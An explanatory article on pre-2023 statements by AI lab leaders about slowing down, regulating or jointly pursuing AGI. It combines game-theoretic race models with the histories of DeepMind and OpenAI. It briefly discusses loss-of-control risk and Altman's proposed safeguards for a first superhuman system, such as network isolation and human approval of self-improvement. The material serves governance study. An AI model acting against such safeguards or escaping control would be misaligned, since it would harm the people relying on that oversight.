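# What AI Lab Leaders Said Before 2023 About Slowing Down or Collaborating Near AGI

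## The labs, their leaders and three games between rivals

Before 2023, the heads of several artificial intelligence companies said publicly that the last steps toward human-level AI should be slower, more collaborative or more regulated than earlier ones. They were also competing to take those steps first. Their companies, which the field calls labs, were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

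Leaders might call for restraint for different reasons. One may want to proceed carefully, and be deterred only by the fear that rivals will not do the same. Another may want rivals to slow down, but would speed past them if they did. A third may want everyone to join a single project, provided it is their own. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a well-known game for each situation. The three leaders could give much the same speech, but they would act differently once a rival agreed to what they proposed.

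### The labs and the people

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014. Hassabis, a neuroscientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, led it until August 2026, when he stepped down as chief executive, as Nolan reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026), and became chairman of the unit and chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Legg, who wrote a 2008 doctoral thesis titled *Machine Super Intelligence*, is DeepMind's chief AGI scientist. Suleyman ran DeepMind's applied work, left, co-founded the startup Inflection AI in 2022 and now heads Microsoft AI.

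OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit. Fortune (2015) reported that its co-chairs were Sam Altman, of the startup accelerator Y Combinator, and Elon Musk, head of Tesla and SpaceX. Ilya Sutskever, a former Google research scientist, directed research, and Greg Brockman, from the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of OpenAI*, the founding came amid concern that a few companies or governments could end up controlling advanced AI. Musk left the board in 2018, and Altman became chief executive in 2019. Musk started a competing company, xAI, in 2023.

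Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI before leaving with a group of colleagues. In 2021 they founded Anthropic, and Amodei became its chief executive.

### AGI and the fear of a race

Definitions of AGI differ in how capable the AI must be. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) defines it as AI that can replace human thought on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a higher standard, the level of the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. Two labs with different definitions would therefore think a promise that takes effect "near AGI" applied at different times.

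People fear a race to AGI because the first one could give its owner a lasting lead over everyone else, or even the power to dominate them, making second place worth very little. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of such a race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI and each has a reason to skimp on safety to finish first. In the model, more teams or more enmity between them can raise the risk of disaster.

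In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, explained how skimping on safety spreads between companies. If one company spends less on safety so as to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse. The others then have a reason to cut their own safety work to regain their position. If they all do so, they end up roughly where they would have been anyway, but each is building a riskier system. Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they generally don't race like this. Askell and colleagues think the most likely reason is that regulation, liability and market pressure have made those companies bear more of the cost of unsafe products. In 2019 there was little regulation aimed at AI.

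The argument assumes that coming first is a large advantage. In ordinary markets it sometimes isn't, because a latecomer can learn from the first company's research and mistakes. Askell and colleagues therefore present their analysis as a study of the more pessimistic cases. A lab leader who expects AGI to arrive as a sudden jump has less reason to be reassured by this, since the next best system might then be years behind.

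### The assurance game

Two labs, A and B, must each choose to be careful or to race. Being careful means maintaining an acceptable level of safety work. Labs that cooperate in this way can still compete over products, staff and research. In each cell, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Lab A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

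This is an assurance game, or stag hunt. A does best by being careful if B is careful (4 against 3) and by racing if B races (2 against 0). Mutual care and mutual racing are therefore both stable, because neither lab gains by changing course alone. Both labs prefer mutual care, but if they are already racing, neither can get there without the other.

The older name comes from a story of Rousseau's, which Skyrms (2001) retells in *The Stag Hunt*. Hunters can bring down a deer only if each stays at his post, and any of them can leave to catch a hare. Skyrms gives 4 to a hunter who shares a deer, 3 to one who goes after hare, and nothing to one who waits for the deer alone. He also allows a version in which a hare hunter does better when the other hunter is after deer, because no one else is competing for the hare. The table above matches that version, because racing has a higher payoff against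 a careful rival than against another racer.

How sure must A be of B? Let *p* be the chance, in A's eyes, that B will be careful. Care earns A an average of 4*p*, because it gets nothing when B races. Racing earns 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), which comes to *p* + 2. Care is therefore the better choice when

4*p* > *p* + 2, or *p* > 2/3,

and the two choices are level at exactly 2/3. At even odds, care earns 2 and racing 2.5. A leader with no idea what the rival will do therefore races, although that same leader likes mutual care best of all the outcomes.

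Cooperation is harder with more labs. Suppose there are five, and one racer is enough to spoil the result. A careful lab then gets 4 if the other four are all careful and 0 otherwise, while a racing lab gets 3 if the other four are all careful and 2 otherwise. The calculation is the same as before, except that *p* is now the chance that all four are careful. If they decide independently, each with chance *q* of being careful, then *q*⁴ must be at least 2/3, so *q* must be at least about 0.904. With three labs the figure is about 0.82. Skyrms quotes David Hume making a similar point, that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand people cannot.

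This arithmetic is a problem for anyone who founds a new lab to be the careful one. Unless the existing labs trust the newcomer completely, its arrival means they need to trust one another more. However, this result depends heavily on the assumption of independence. A law that reliably bound all four rivals would replace four separate bets with one, which would again need a 2/3 chance.

Nobody has measured these payoffs, and different ones would give a different threshold, but they illustrate which changes help. Besides greater trust, Askell and colleagues list four: a larger gain from mutual care, a smaller loss from being careful alone, a smaller gain from racing alone, and a larger loss when everyone races. In this table, making any one of these four changes by one point for each lab lowers the threshold from 2/3 to 1/2.

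### The prisoner's dilemma

Now change the 3 to a 5, so that racing alone pays better than mutual care.

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Lab A races** | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does. Racing gets A 5 instead of 4 if B is careful, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 4 each by being careful. Trust doesn't solve this, because A gets one point more by racing even when certain that B will be careful. In the assurance game, care was the better choice if *p*, the probability that B is careful, was above 2/3. Here *p* would have to be above 2, which is impossible.

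One game changes gradually into the other. If racing alone is worth 3.5 to A, A must be 80% sure that B will hold back before doing the same, and if it is worth 4, A must be certain. The choice therefore depends a good deal on how much a leader values arriving first while rivals hold back, which in turn depends on how dangerous the leader thinks the technology is.

*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay, gives a formula for that dependence. It assigns a value of 0 to the outcome in which nobody builds the system. *W* is the value of winning, *D* is the size of the loss in a catastrophe, and *x* is the chance that whoever builds first loses control of the system. Building alone is then worth (1 − *x*)*W* − *xD*. While this is above 0, each side wants to build even if the other refrains, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Once *x* passes *W*/(*W* + *D*), each side would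 rather refrain if the other does, and the game becomes a stag hunt. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the switch comes at a risk of 10%, and if it is 99 times as bad, at 1%. The switching point doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival, although people usually give that fear as their reason for racing. The essay adds that Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10% or more.

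Applying this model to the heads of labs has two weak points. First, a reader of the essay objected that *W* may be enormous for one person, since fast progress could decide whether that person dies of old age or lives more or less forever. A larger *W* raises the switching point. Second, the model gives both sides the same *x*. A leader who believes that their own lab would handle AGI more safely than the others will assign a lower risk to winning, and can face a prisoner's dilemma while honestly describing the technology as dangerous. That belief would also give them a reason to found a lab.

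Work on rivalry between countries makes similar arguments. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation becomes more stable once the perceived downsides of AGI exceed the advantage of being first, although rivals may still accelerate. Both findings fit an assurance game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with a prisoner's dilemma that uses the assurance table's numbers with the top two swapped, so racing alone scores 4 and mutual restraint scores 3. They then argue that racing is riskier than its supporters think, which lowers mutual racing from 2 to 1, and that winning is less decisive, which lowers racing alone from 4 to 3. They conclude that racing no longer dominates. On those numbers, however, racing still never does worse than restraint. The two tie at 3 if the other side holds back, and racing scores 1 against 0 if the other side races. Their more persuasive argument is that one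 side's racing makes the other more likely to race, which a table of simultaneous choices leaves out.

Skyrms shows that repetition can also turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose the game in the second table is repeated, with a 50% chance of another round after each one. A lab can always race, or it can start careful and switch to racing permanently once its rival races. If both labs start careful, each earns an average total of 8 over all rounds. If only one starts careful, it earns 2 and its rival earns 7. If both always race, each earns 4. In the resulting assurance game, the required trust happens to be 2/3 again.

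This works only if there is a later round in which to punish a cheat. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress would make AI development more like a game that companies play once, giving them less reason to cooperate. The lab leaders' statements were about the final stretch before AGI, when later rounds are least certain.

A leader may not want both sides to be careful. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players earn more in each round than two safe ones, an ordering that game theorists call Deadlock. Two safe players can do better overall only because the unsafe players' risk of losing everything accumulates. Over the whole game, two players who are always safe expect 59 points each, while two who are always unsafe expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of escaping disaster. If the total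 risk of disaster is below about 13%, the players have no reason to want a joint slowdown.

### The contest over leadership

In the first two games, the labs remain separate. Some of the early hopes for AGI involved a single shared effort, where the labs disagree over who leads it. Game theory textbooks call this game the battle of the sexes.

| | Lab B backs A's project | Lab B backs its own project |
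|---|---|---|
| **Lab A backs its own project** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Lab A backs B's project** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

If both labs choose the same project, the lab that owns it gets 3 and the lab that joins gets 2. If they split, both get nothing. Each lab would therefore rather join the other's project than divide the effort, but would most like the other to join its own. If *r* is the chance that lab B gives way, lab A can expect 3*r* from insisting on its own project and 2(1 − *r*) from joining B's, so A should insist whenever *r* is above 2/5. This means it can be reasonable for a leader to insist even if they think the rival will probably refuse to give way.

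If the labs cannot settle this beforehand, the game has an equilibrium in which each insists with probability 3/5. They then split 52% of the time and average 1.2 each, less than the 2 either would get by joining the other. Better information about the rival's safety work would not help, because neither lab doubts that the other wants a joint project. They need a way to choose a leader, or a body that neither of them runs.

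### What each game predicts a leader would say and do

A lab can offer a conditional slowdown, which takes effect only if its rivals slow down too, or a unilateral slowdown, which goes ahead whatever they do.

In an assurance game, a lab leader would offer a conditional slowdown and keep to it, because once the rivals are careful, being careful yields 4 and racing only 3. The same leader would refuse to slow down unilaterally if the rivals seemed likely to race. A lab that races while its head asks for caution would therefore contradict itself only if it kept racing after getting good evidence that its rivals were being careful. Until then, we would expect the leader to ask for ways to check on other labs and to show some willingness to let them check on the leader's own, since a lab gains when its rivals have more reason to trust it. Verification would be the hard part of a treaty between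 such players, which *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* says would not strictly need enforcement.

How much the labs should know about each other is less settled. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms find a slower pace harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. In that model, labs are trying to keep to a common pace, and information can expose a cheat. In *Racing to the precipice*, more information increases the danger because the labs are simply racing, and it can show a lab how much safety it must give up to stay in contention. A player in an assurance game mainly needs to know its rival's intentions, which is different from knowing its strength.

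A leader in a prisoner's dilemma gains from a rival's restraint, and so has good reason to praise restraint in general. Such a leader may even propose a conditional slowdown, but would do better by breaking it unless there were a penalty. In the second table, a fine of 1.5 points on any lab that races turns the game into an assurance game, in which A needs to be only 50% sure that B will take care. A fine of more than 2 points makes care the better choice whatever B does. This leader might therefore ask for a law, if it bound everyone. An assurance player would welcome the same law as a source of reassurance, so a call for regulation does not show which game a leader is in. A leader's conduct when a specific rule would bind their own lab is better evidence than a general request, which may be cheap talk, a statement the speaker gives up nothing to make.

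Rivals may also have different payoffs. If A has those in the first table and B has those in the second, B will race, and A, knowing this, will race too. Among five labs, one with B's payoffs is enough to spoil the result. So a leader who sincerely wants mutual care but believes that one competitor does not will behave much like someone in a prisoner's dilemma, and will tend to ask for the same enforcement.

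In a contest over leadership, each side's leader would praise a joint effort under their own control, warn against division, and object more to the rival's control than to its speed. They might start a second project and invite the first to join. A leader's choice is most revealing when the rival's project is the only joint one left. In this game, the leader would eventually join and accept the payoff of 2, however long they had held out for the 3.

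## 2010 to 2019: DeepMind's plan for one careful project

DeepMind's founders hoped that a race to AGI would never start. Their early strategy, the single-project plan (some sources call it the singleton scenario), was for one careful team to build AGI for everyone. The team would gather the best researchers in one organisation and reach AGI before anyone else. With no close rival, it could take as long as it needed to make the system safe, then share the results with the world.

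A lab can stop to work on safety without being overtaken if the next best lab is years behind. To keep that lead, it has to employ most of the people who could help another lab catch up. It also needs enough money to work for many years without a product, and an owner who will let it wait when AGI looks most valuable. DeepMind's founders sold the company in 2014 to get the money, then spent years trying to regain some control.

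### What the founders said, and when

The fullest account of the plan is Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a biography of Hassabis. Mallaby writes that Hassabis imagined elite scientists in a secluded research centre, working only on safe superintelligence, and that the idea came up in conversation from time to time. At a talk in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Mallaby recalled Hassabis saying that the location of DeepMind's first office was perfect "because we are the new Manhattan Project", a reference to the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. The office was near the London crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

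Mallaby interviewed Hassabis for more than 30 hours and spoke to about a hundred other people. However, he told Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence* that he began the research around the end of 2022. By then DeepMind had strong rivals and the plan had failed. Hassabis was describing the plan from memory, and had some interest in being remembered as having wanted an alternative to the race.

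The founders' public statements at the time were more modest. Hassabis first mentioned DeepMind in public in August 2010, at the Singularity Summit in San Francisco. His speech was about building AGI by imitating the brain's general methods, according to Hodson's 2019 article *DeepMind and Google*. The company's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, which is close to the plan's last step but doesn't specify how many labs there should be. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Hassabis also told employees DeepMind would stay independent, because he believed this was the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous.

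Mallaby told Goldsmith in *The Many Challenges of AI Safety* that Hassabis and Legg got to know each other at a lecture on AI safety. Legg predicted in the lecture that by about 2030 AI systems would be cleverer than people, have objectives of their own and perhaps begin to threaten humans. Someone who believes this has a reason to start early and be careful, but could still favour several careful labs over one.

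Suleyman talked more about oversight. When someone asked him in 2016 what gave Google the right to choose the members of DeepMind's ethics board without any outside check, he said he had put exactly the same point to Larry Page, Google's co-founder (Nature World News, 2016). He also said the dangers the board had been created for were decades away. He later told Metz and colleagues that the goal was never to eliminate such technologies or pause their development, only to reduce the harm.

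The evidence from the time shows that the founders wanted AGI, feared it and thought a corporation should not control it alone. Metz and colleagues add that the founders believed their understanding of the risks put them in a unique position to protect the world. The four-step plan is consistent with this evidence, but Mallaby's book is the main source for the claim that it was an explicit strategy.

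### The 2014 sale to Google

The plan's first difficulty was keeping the best researchers together. In late 2012 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Toronto, auctioned his services and those of two graduate students, one of them Sutskever. DeepMind bid but soon dropped out, and Google won at $44 million. Metz and colleagues write that Hassabis saw large companies entering the market for talent and decided he had no choice but to sell DeepMind. Hodson disagrees, reporting that DeepMind had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for research by designing games. Mallaby thinks the need for capital was real. DeepMind's first major investor, Peter Thiel, had stopped putting in money, and the research would become much more expensive.

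The founders set two conditions for selling the company. No one could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee its AGI technology. Facebook offered the founders more money than Google did, but Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, would not accept the conditions. Google accepted them and bought the company in January 2014 for about $650 million.

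The founders had reasons besides safety to choose Google, which makes turning down the larger payout weaker evidence of how much they valued the safety conditions. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that Hassabis had tested Zuckerberg over dinner by bringing up augmented reality and 3D printing. Zuckerberg was as enthusiastic about those as about AI, and Hassabis concluded that he was not serious. Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, also tried to buy it, but Hassabis pointed out that Musk lacked the computing power, which Google had in abundance. The founders might have chosen Google without any safety conditions, so the money they gave up is an upper limit on what they paid for those conditions.

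Hodson reports that in the year before the sale, the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It put DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever DeepMind might create it, under the control of an Ethics Board. A person familiar with the deal told Hodson that this gave DeepMind solid legal backing against its owner. Another source said that all three founders sat on the board.

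Mallaby gave a less favourable account, telling Goldsmith that Google "kind of reneged" on the agreement. Both accounts could be correct, since a contract about a technology that doesn't exist yet may leave an owner free to ignore the board until it does. Such a contract also requires someone to decide that a system counts as AGI, which the owner and the board could easily dispute.

The military condition did not last either. According to *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, a July 2026 commentary, Google agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for essentially whatever the government wants, including autonomous weapons.

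### The meeting at SpaceX

The board met on 14 August 2015 in a conference room next to Musk's office at SpaceX in California. Mallaby writes that DeepMind arranged the meeting to give some substance to Google's promise of oversight. Hassabis also hoped that letting Musk host it would win over people who might otherwise become competitors and interest them in a single project.

*Ego, Fear and Money* (2023), ABS News Service's fuller version of the article by Metz and colleagues, names many of those present. Google sent Page, its other co-founder Sergey Brin and its chairman Eric Schmidt. Reid Hoffman, the investor who co-founded LinkedIn, attended, as did Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies threats to humanity's survival. DeepMind's founders told the group that the company was pressing ahead, and that they knew the technology carried serious risks.

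Suleyman then gave a presentation titled "The Pitchforkers Are Coming". He argued that AI would spread disinformation and replace a great many jobs, and that the public would blame Google. He said the company would have to share its wealth, for instance by helping to pay for a universal basic income. Musk agreed, but Schmidt thought the worries were completely overblown, and Page said AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. The board never held a second meeting.

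Google's leaders and DeepMind's founders evidently disagreed about whether there was a serious problem to solve. The argument people later described to reporters was about unemployment, although the board was meant to control AGI. Page and Musk had also stopped speaking after Musk's birthday party that July, where Page called him a "specieist" for putting humans ahead of digital life. Musk, who had tried to buy DeepMind, was unhappy that Google owned it. The board would have struggled even if everyone had agreed about jobs, because it was made up of Google, DeepMind and Musk, who all had a stake in the company it was overseeing or had wanted one.

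Four months later Musk and Altman announced OpenAI, and Hoffman was among those who pledged money. According to Mallaby, Hassabis felt that he had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and that they had listened to DeepMind's plans and then used them against him. In the interview with Mounk, Mallaby said Musk had already set up OpenAI by the time of the meeting. That is too early, although within weeks of the July party Musk did have dinner with Altman and several researchers to discuss a new lab.

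Musk could have drawn a different lesson from the same afternoon, when he heard the people with legal control of DeepMind dismiss the dangers that worried him. Hassabis was offering him a place on a board, but Google would still own the laboratory, and someone who distrusted Google had little reason to accept. This resembles the contest over leadership, but Musk may also never have wanted a joint project.

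The single-project plan was in some trouble even without OpenAI, because Google had a second AI laboratory in California, Google Brain, and Mallaby says the two teams competed and disliked each other. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that DeepMind was annoyed to see Sutskever leave Google for OpenAI, but thought it was far ahead and did not really worry until OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022.

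### Project Mario

With the ethics board inactive, DeepMind's founders tried to change DeepMind's legal relationship with Google. Mallaby dates this effort, called Project Mario, to 2016–2019. The founders proposed a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Google's parent company Alphabet and three independents. If the board decided by simple majority, either company would need at least two votes besides those of its own three members. Alphabet, which owned DeepMind outright, would have held a third of the votes over DeepMind's most important technology.

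The founders also prepared for a refusal. Mallaby describes a $5 billion fallback plan and an offer of $1 billion from Hoffman, one of the two men who Hassabis felt had betrayed him in 2015. DeepMind lost about $660 million in 2019. At that rate, $5 billion would have lasted roughly seven and a half years and Hoffman's share about 18 months, not counting the higher price of computing outside Google.

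In 2018 the talks got as far as a term sheet, a summary of a deal's main points that usually comes before a binding contract. That November, with no binding contract in place, Google created its own health division and, days later, announced that the new division would take over DeepMind's. Hodson found that DeepMind had given its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts or services, and many people thought the move broke that promise. DeepMind replied that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent.

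The larger deal then collapsed. Mallaby told Mounk this was because a for-profit company could not accept outsiders having a say over its technology. TechYes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report from May 2021, gives a similar account. The founders had suggested a nonprofit legal structure, reasoning that no single corporation should control such powerful AI. Google answered that this made no sense after all the money it had spent on DeepMind. Instead, a review council staffed mostly by senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work. DeepMind did not tell its staff that the talks were over until April 2021, two years after they had faded away by Mallaby's account. It said publicly that it had naturally explored different structures over the years, and was proud to have both operational autonomy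 and Alphabet's full support.

Other reporting supports the broad outline of Mallaby's account. Metz and colleagues reported the sale conditions and the SpaceX meeting, and the fuller version of their article adds an attempt to break away in 2017. The Wall Street Journal independently reported the failed negotiations. Mallaby's book is the only source for the nine-member board, the $5 billion plan, Hoffman's offer and the term sheet, and for Hassabis's motives for the SpaceX meeting and his anger afterwards. Mallaby had leaked documents from inside the company. He told Goldsmith that Hassabis's general counsel had tried to stop him from publishing the story, which suggests that it was sensitive but does not confirm any particular figure.

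### What the attempt cost

These efforts are mixed evidence of the founders' sincerity. They put about three years of work into the talks and strained their relations with the company that paid for their research. A nonprofit structure would also have limited how much they could earn from AGI, but Google rejected it, so they never had to accept that limit and Hoffman never had to provide the $1 billion. The fuller version of the article by Metz and colleagues reports that Google responded to the 2017 breakaway attempt by raising the pay and stock awards of DeepMind's founders and staff, who then stayed. The founders might have made the same threat if they had only wanted more money.

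Because the talks were secret, Hassabis was not trying to impress the public, which makes them better evidence of what he wanted than a speech would be. But the secrecy also meant that competitors, apart from Hoffman, who had backed OpenAI, had little way of knowing that DeepMind's leaders were asking for outside control. They saw that Google owned the leading AGI laboratory and that its ethics board had gone quiet. If the labs lacked mutual trust, the talks did almost nothing to build it, even though they showed DeepMind's good intentions.

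### Two explanations of the failure

Hassabis now thinks the whole approach was mistaken. "Safety isn't about governance structures," he told Mallaby. He and Suleyman had wanted a "trustless" arrangement that would keep AGI safe even if DeepMind and Google did not trust each other. Hassabis says this could not work because a board would probably fail to do the right thing in a crisis, and a charter written years in advance would set the wrong limits. He also says that negotiating such protections showed Google that DeepMind distrusted it, which made real trust harder to build. So he decided to work more closely with Google, earn its confidence and be part of the discussion when a safety question came up. He described the change as growing up, from idealist to realist.

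His doubts about boards have some support. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its formal power to remove Altman, then gave way within days under pressure from investors and employees. But an executive inside Google would face the same pressures, and can also be overruled or replaced. Mallaby called Hassabis's position a "flimsy scaffolding of reassurance for an alarmed world", and said that by the end of the book Hassabis had admitted that his hope of controlling the technology and making it safe had not worked out.

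A decision-making role is also useful only while someone holds it. When Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind in August 2026, its chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over and now reports to Google's chief executive, according to Axios's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Hassabis wrote to staff that he wanted time for the big picture and to "help influence what is to come". An engineer quoted in Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) said the company had been slowly moving reporting lines away from him for a while. Google disputed that power was shifting to its California headquarters, and Hassabis may still have considerable influence as chairman. But that influence now depends on other people choosing to listen to him, which the 2014 conditions were supposed to prevent.

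The talks may instead have failed because both sides wanted control. Google would not give up authority over a company it had bought, and DeepMind's founders wanted more authority than the sale had left them. Their proposal for a nine-member board fits this explanation as well as it fits a sincere wish for oversight, because the board would have reduced Alphabet's power and increased DeepMind's without requiring the founders to give up any control. An offer to leave their own three seats empty would have been stronger evidence that they wanted oversight.

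DeepMind's health work offers rare evidence of how its leaders treated outside oversight. Suleyman set up an independent panel to review the work, and one member, Mike Bracken, asked for the powers that non-executive directors have in a company. According to Hodson's sources, Suleyman scoffed, and Bracken resigned in December 2017, worried that the panel was mostly window-dressing. A DeepMind spokesperson did not recall the exchange. The panel's chair, Julian Huppert, defended the arrangement as more radical than Bracken had expected, because members could speak publicly about what they found. At the time, DeepMind's founders were asking Google to give outsiders votes over AGI, but DeepMind offered its own outside reviewers only the right to criticise.

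## 2014 to 2017: Altman and Musk call for regulation and found a rival lab

While DeepMind's founders were trying to limit Google's power over AGI through private contracts, Altman and Musk publicly asked governments to supervise AI. Musk first did so in October 2014 and Altman in early 2015, when neither ran an AI lab. By December 2015 they were co-chairs of OpenAI, which they hoped would build AGI before Google.

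Many of their private emails became public because Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit mission the founders had agreed on. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026, as Tabios reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The emails show what the founders told each other at the time, and are more reliable than the complaints Musk's lawyers filed, which give his side of the dispute.

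### Musk at MIT

At a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 24 October 2014, someone asked Musk whether he had any plans to enter the field of AI. According to the transcript in The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’*, he didn't answer the question, but said that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and that he was "increasingly inclined to think" there should be some regulatory oversight, perhaps both national and international. He did not suggest a rule or a regulator.

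Musk, Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher had already invested $40 million in Vicarious, a company that planned to build an artificial brain, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014). Musk had told CNBC that he wanted to keep an eye on AI. He had also tried to stop DeepMind's sale to Google. According to his *Complaint* (2024), he told Hassabis in an hour-long call that Larry Page should not control the future of AI. If that account is right, Musk was worried about who would own AGI before he called for regulation.

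### Altman's two posts

On 25 February 2015 Altman, then president of Y Combinator, published *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post in which he called "superhuman machine intelligence" probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought such a machine could kill everyone without being hostile, perhaps because it needed resources that people were using. He compared this to people washing bacteria off their hands without wishing them ill. He said he could not tell whether such a machine was ten or a hundred years away, but warned that progress could look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical".

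The second post followed in early March. Altman, in *Machine intelligence, part 2*, proposed that the US government, and every other government, regulate the development of superhuman AI. He thought the United States would need a new agency, because the government had lost the technology industry's trust. The rules would have to deal both with people who misused AI on purpose and with accidents. He wanted regulation to do five things:

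1. **Observe progress.** Regulators would look for groups anywhere in the world that were training a superhuman system or getting help from one. Companies would periodically show regulators what their systems could do, without having to disclose how they worked.
2. **Require safeguards past a checkpoint.** Developers might have to work only on computers cut off from any network, have a person approve each round of self-improvement, and let outsiders review parts of the code.
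3. **Constrain the first superhuman system.** Its operating rules would forbid it to harm humanity, directly or indirectly. It would detect other superhuman systems under development but take no action against them, and would otherwise have no effect on the world.
4. **Fund the groups that comply,** especially those doing safety research.
5. **Plan for coexistence.** Altman thought the most optimistic long-term outcome was some kind of merger between humans and machines, but saw no need to work out the details yet.

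Altman acknowledged that nobody knew how to build a system that would obey the third rule, and he doubted the safeguards would prevent anything except accidental errors. He still thought they were worth trying and wanted intensive research to begin at once.

The first and third proposals would have helped most with a race. The first, regular demonstrations to a regulator, would give each lab some evidence about the others, which players in an assurance game lack. The third would make winning less valuable, because a system that could only watch for rivals could not dominate anyone. However, the winner would have to leave the restrictions in place when it had the most to gain by removing them.

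### Good guys and bad guys

Altman's ideal was regulation that would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", because he thought the first superhuman system would probably matter a great deal. This differs from mutual restraint, in which every lab slows down. Some labs would go faster than before, and the regulator would be trying to influence which lab built that system first.

He didn't define either group. If the good guys are whoever follows the rules, the sentence describes an incentive, which the fourth proposal would create. Suppose each careful lab in the assurance game receives a grant worth one point. Care then earns an average of 4*p* + 1 and racing earns *p* + 2, so a lab needs to be only one-third sure that its rival will be careful, compared with two-thirds without the grant. In the prisoner's dilemma, a grant of 1.5 points would have the same effect as the 1.5-point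 fine, making care worthwhile at even odds.

But people who found AI labs generally think of themselves as the good guys, so they could all endorse Altman's sentence and still disagree about which lab to slow down. Within three months Altman told Musk that he would prefer someone other than Google to build AI first. In February 2018 Musk's aide Shivon Zilis urged him to find a way to slow Hassabis down, according to court documents in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified*, though Musk doubted that he could.

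Altman also expected his rules to slow American companies only slightly. He wanted them to produce "minimal drag on innovation", and when he addressed the worry that another country would develop advanced AI first, he said a little regulation was unlikely to overcome the US lead in talent. He also had no lab of his own that the rules would slow down. His post is therefore good evidence that he wanted oversight, but only weak evidence that he would have accepted a long delay.

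At the end, Altman thanked seven people for reading drafts, "especially Dario", meaning Dario Amodei, later of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two future heads of competing labs had therefore discussed a plan for regulating superhuman AI before either ran a lab. Altman didn't say what Amodei's comments were, so the thanks aren't evidence that Amodei agreed with him about good and bad guys.

### From a letter to a lab

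That March, according to Musk's legal complaints, Altman asked Musk to help write an open letter calling on the US government to regulate AI. They began approaching possible signatories, and in April Hassabis wrote to Musk to say he had heard about the letter from several people. Musk replied that good regulation might even speed AI up in the long run, because without it a serious accident could lead the public to demand a ban on research.

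Five days later, Hassabis announced the first meeting of DeepMind's ethics board, at SpaceX. Musk came to believe that the board was a façade meant to delay regulation, but the *Complaint* cites only the timing as support. Musk also met President Obama in 2015 and argued for regulation, but none followed.

On 25 May Altman wrote to Musk again, in an email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He had been thinking about whether humanity could be stopped from developing AI, and wrote, "I think the answer is almost definitely not." If it was going to happen anyway, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested that Y Combinator start a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which a nonprofit would hold the technology for the world and the researchers would earn what people make at a successful startup. He said they would obviously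 comply with all regulation and "aggressively support" it. Musk replied two hours later that it was probably worth a conversation.

Hassabis, too, had compared DeepMind to the Manhattan Project. Altman thought he could recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers, and DeepMind's plan also depended on gathering the best people in one place. The two projects could not both succeed in this, because they wanted many of the same people.

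A month later Altman sent Musk a fuller proposal. The lab would start with seven to ten people and try to create the first general AI. Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and the technology billionaires Pierre Omidyar and Dustin Moskovitz would decide how to use the technology for the good of the world. Altman thought they should wait until the lab was under way to release the regulation letter, which he could then publish with a message about the constraints the world needed. He was happy to leave Musk's name off the letter. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

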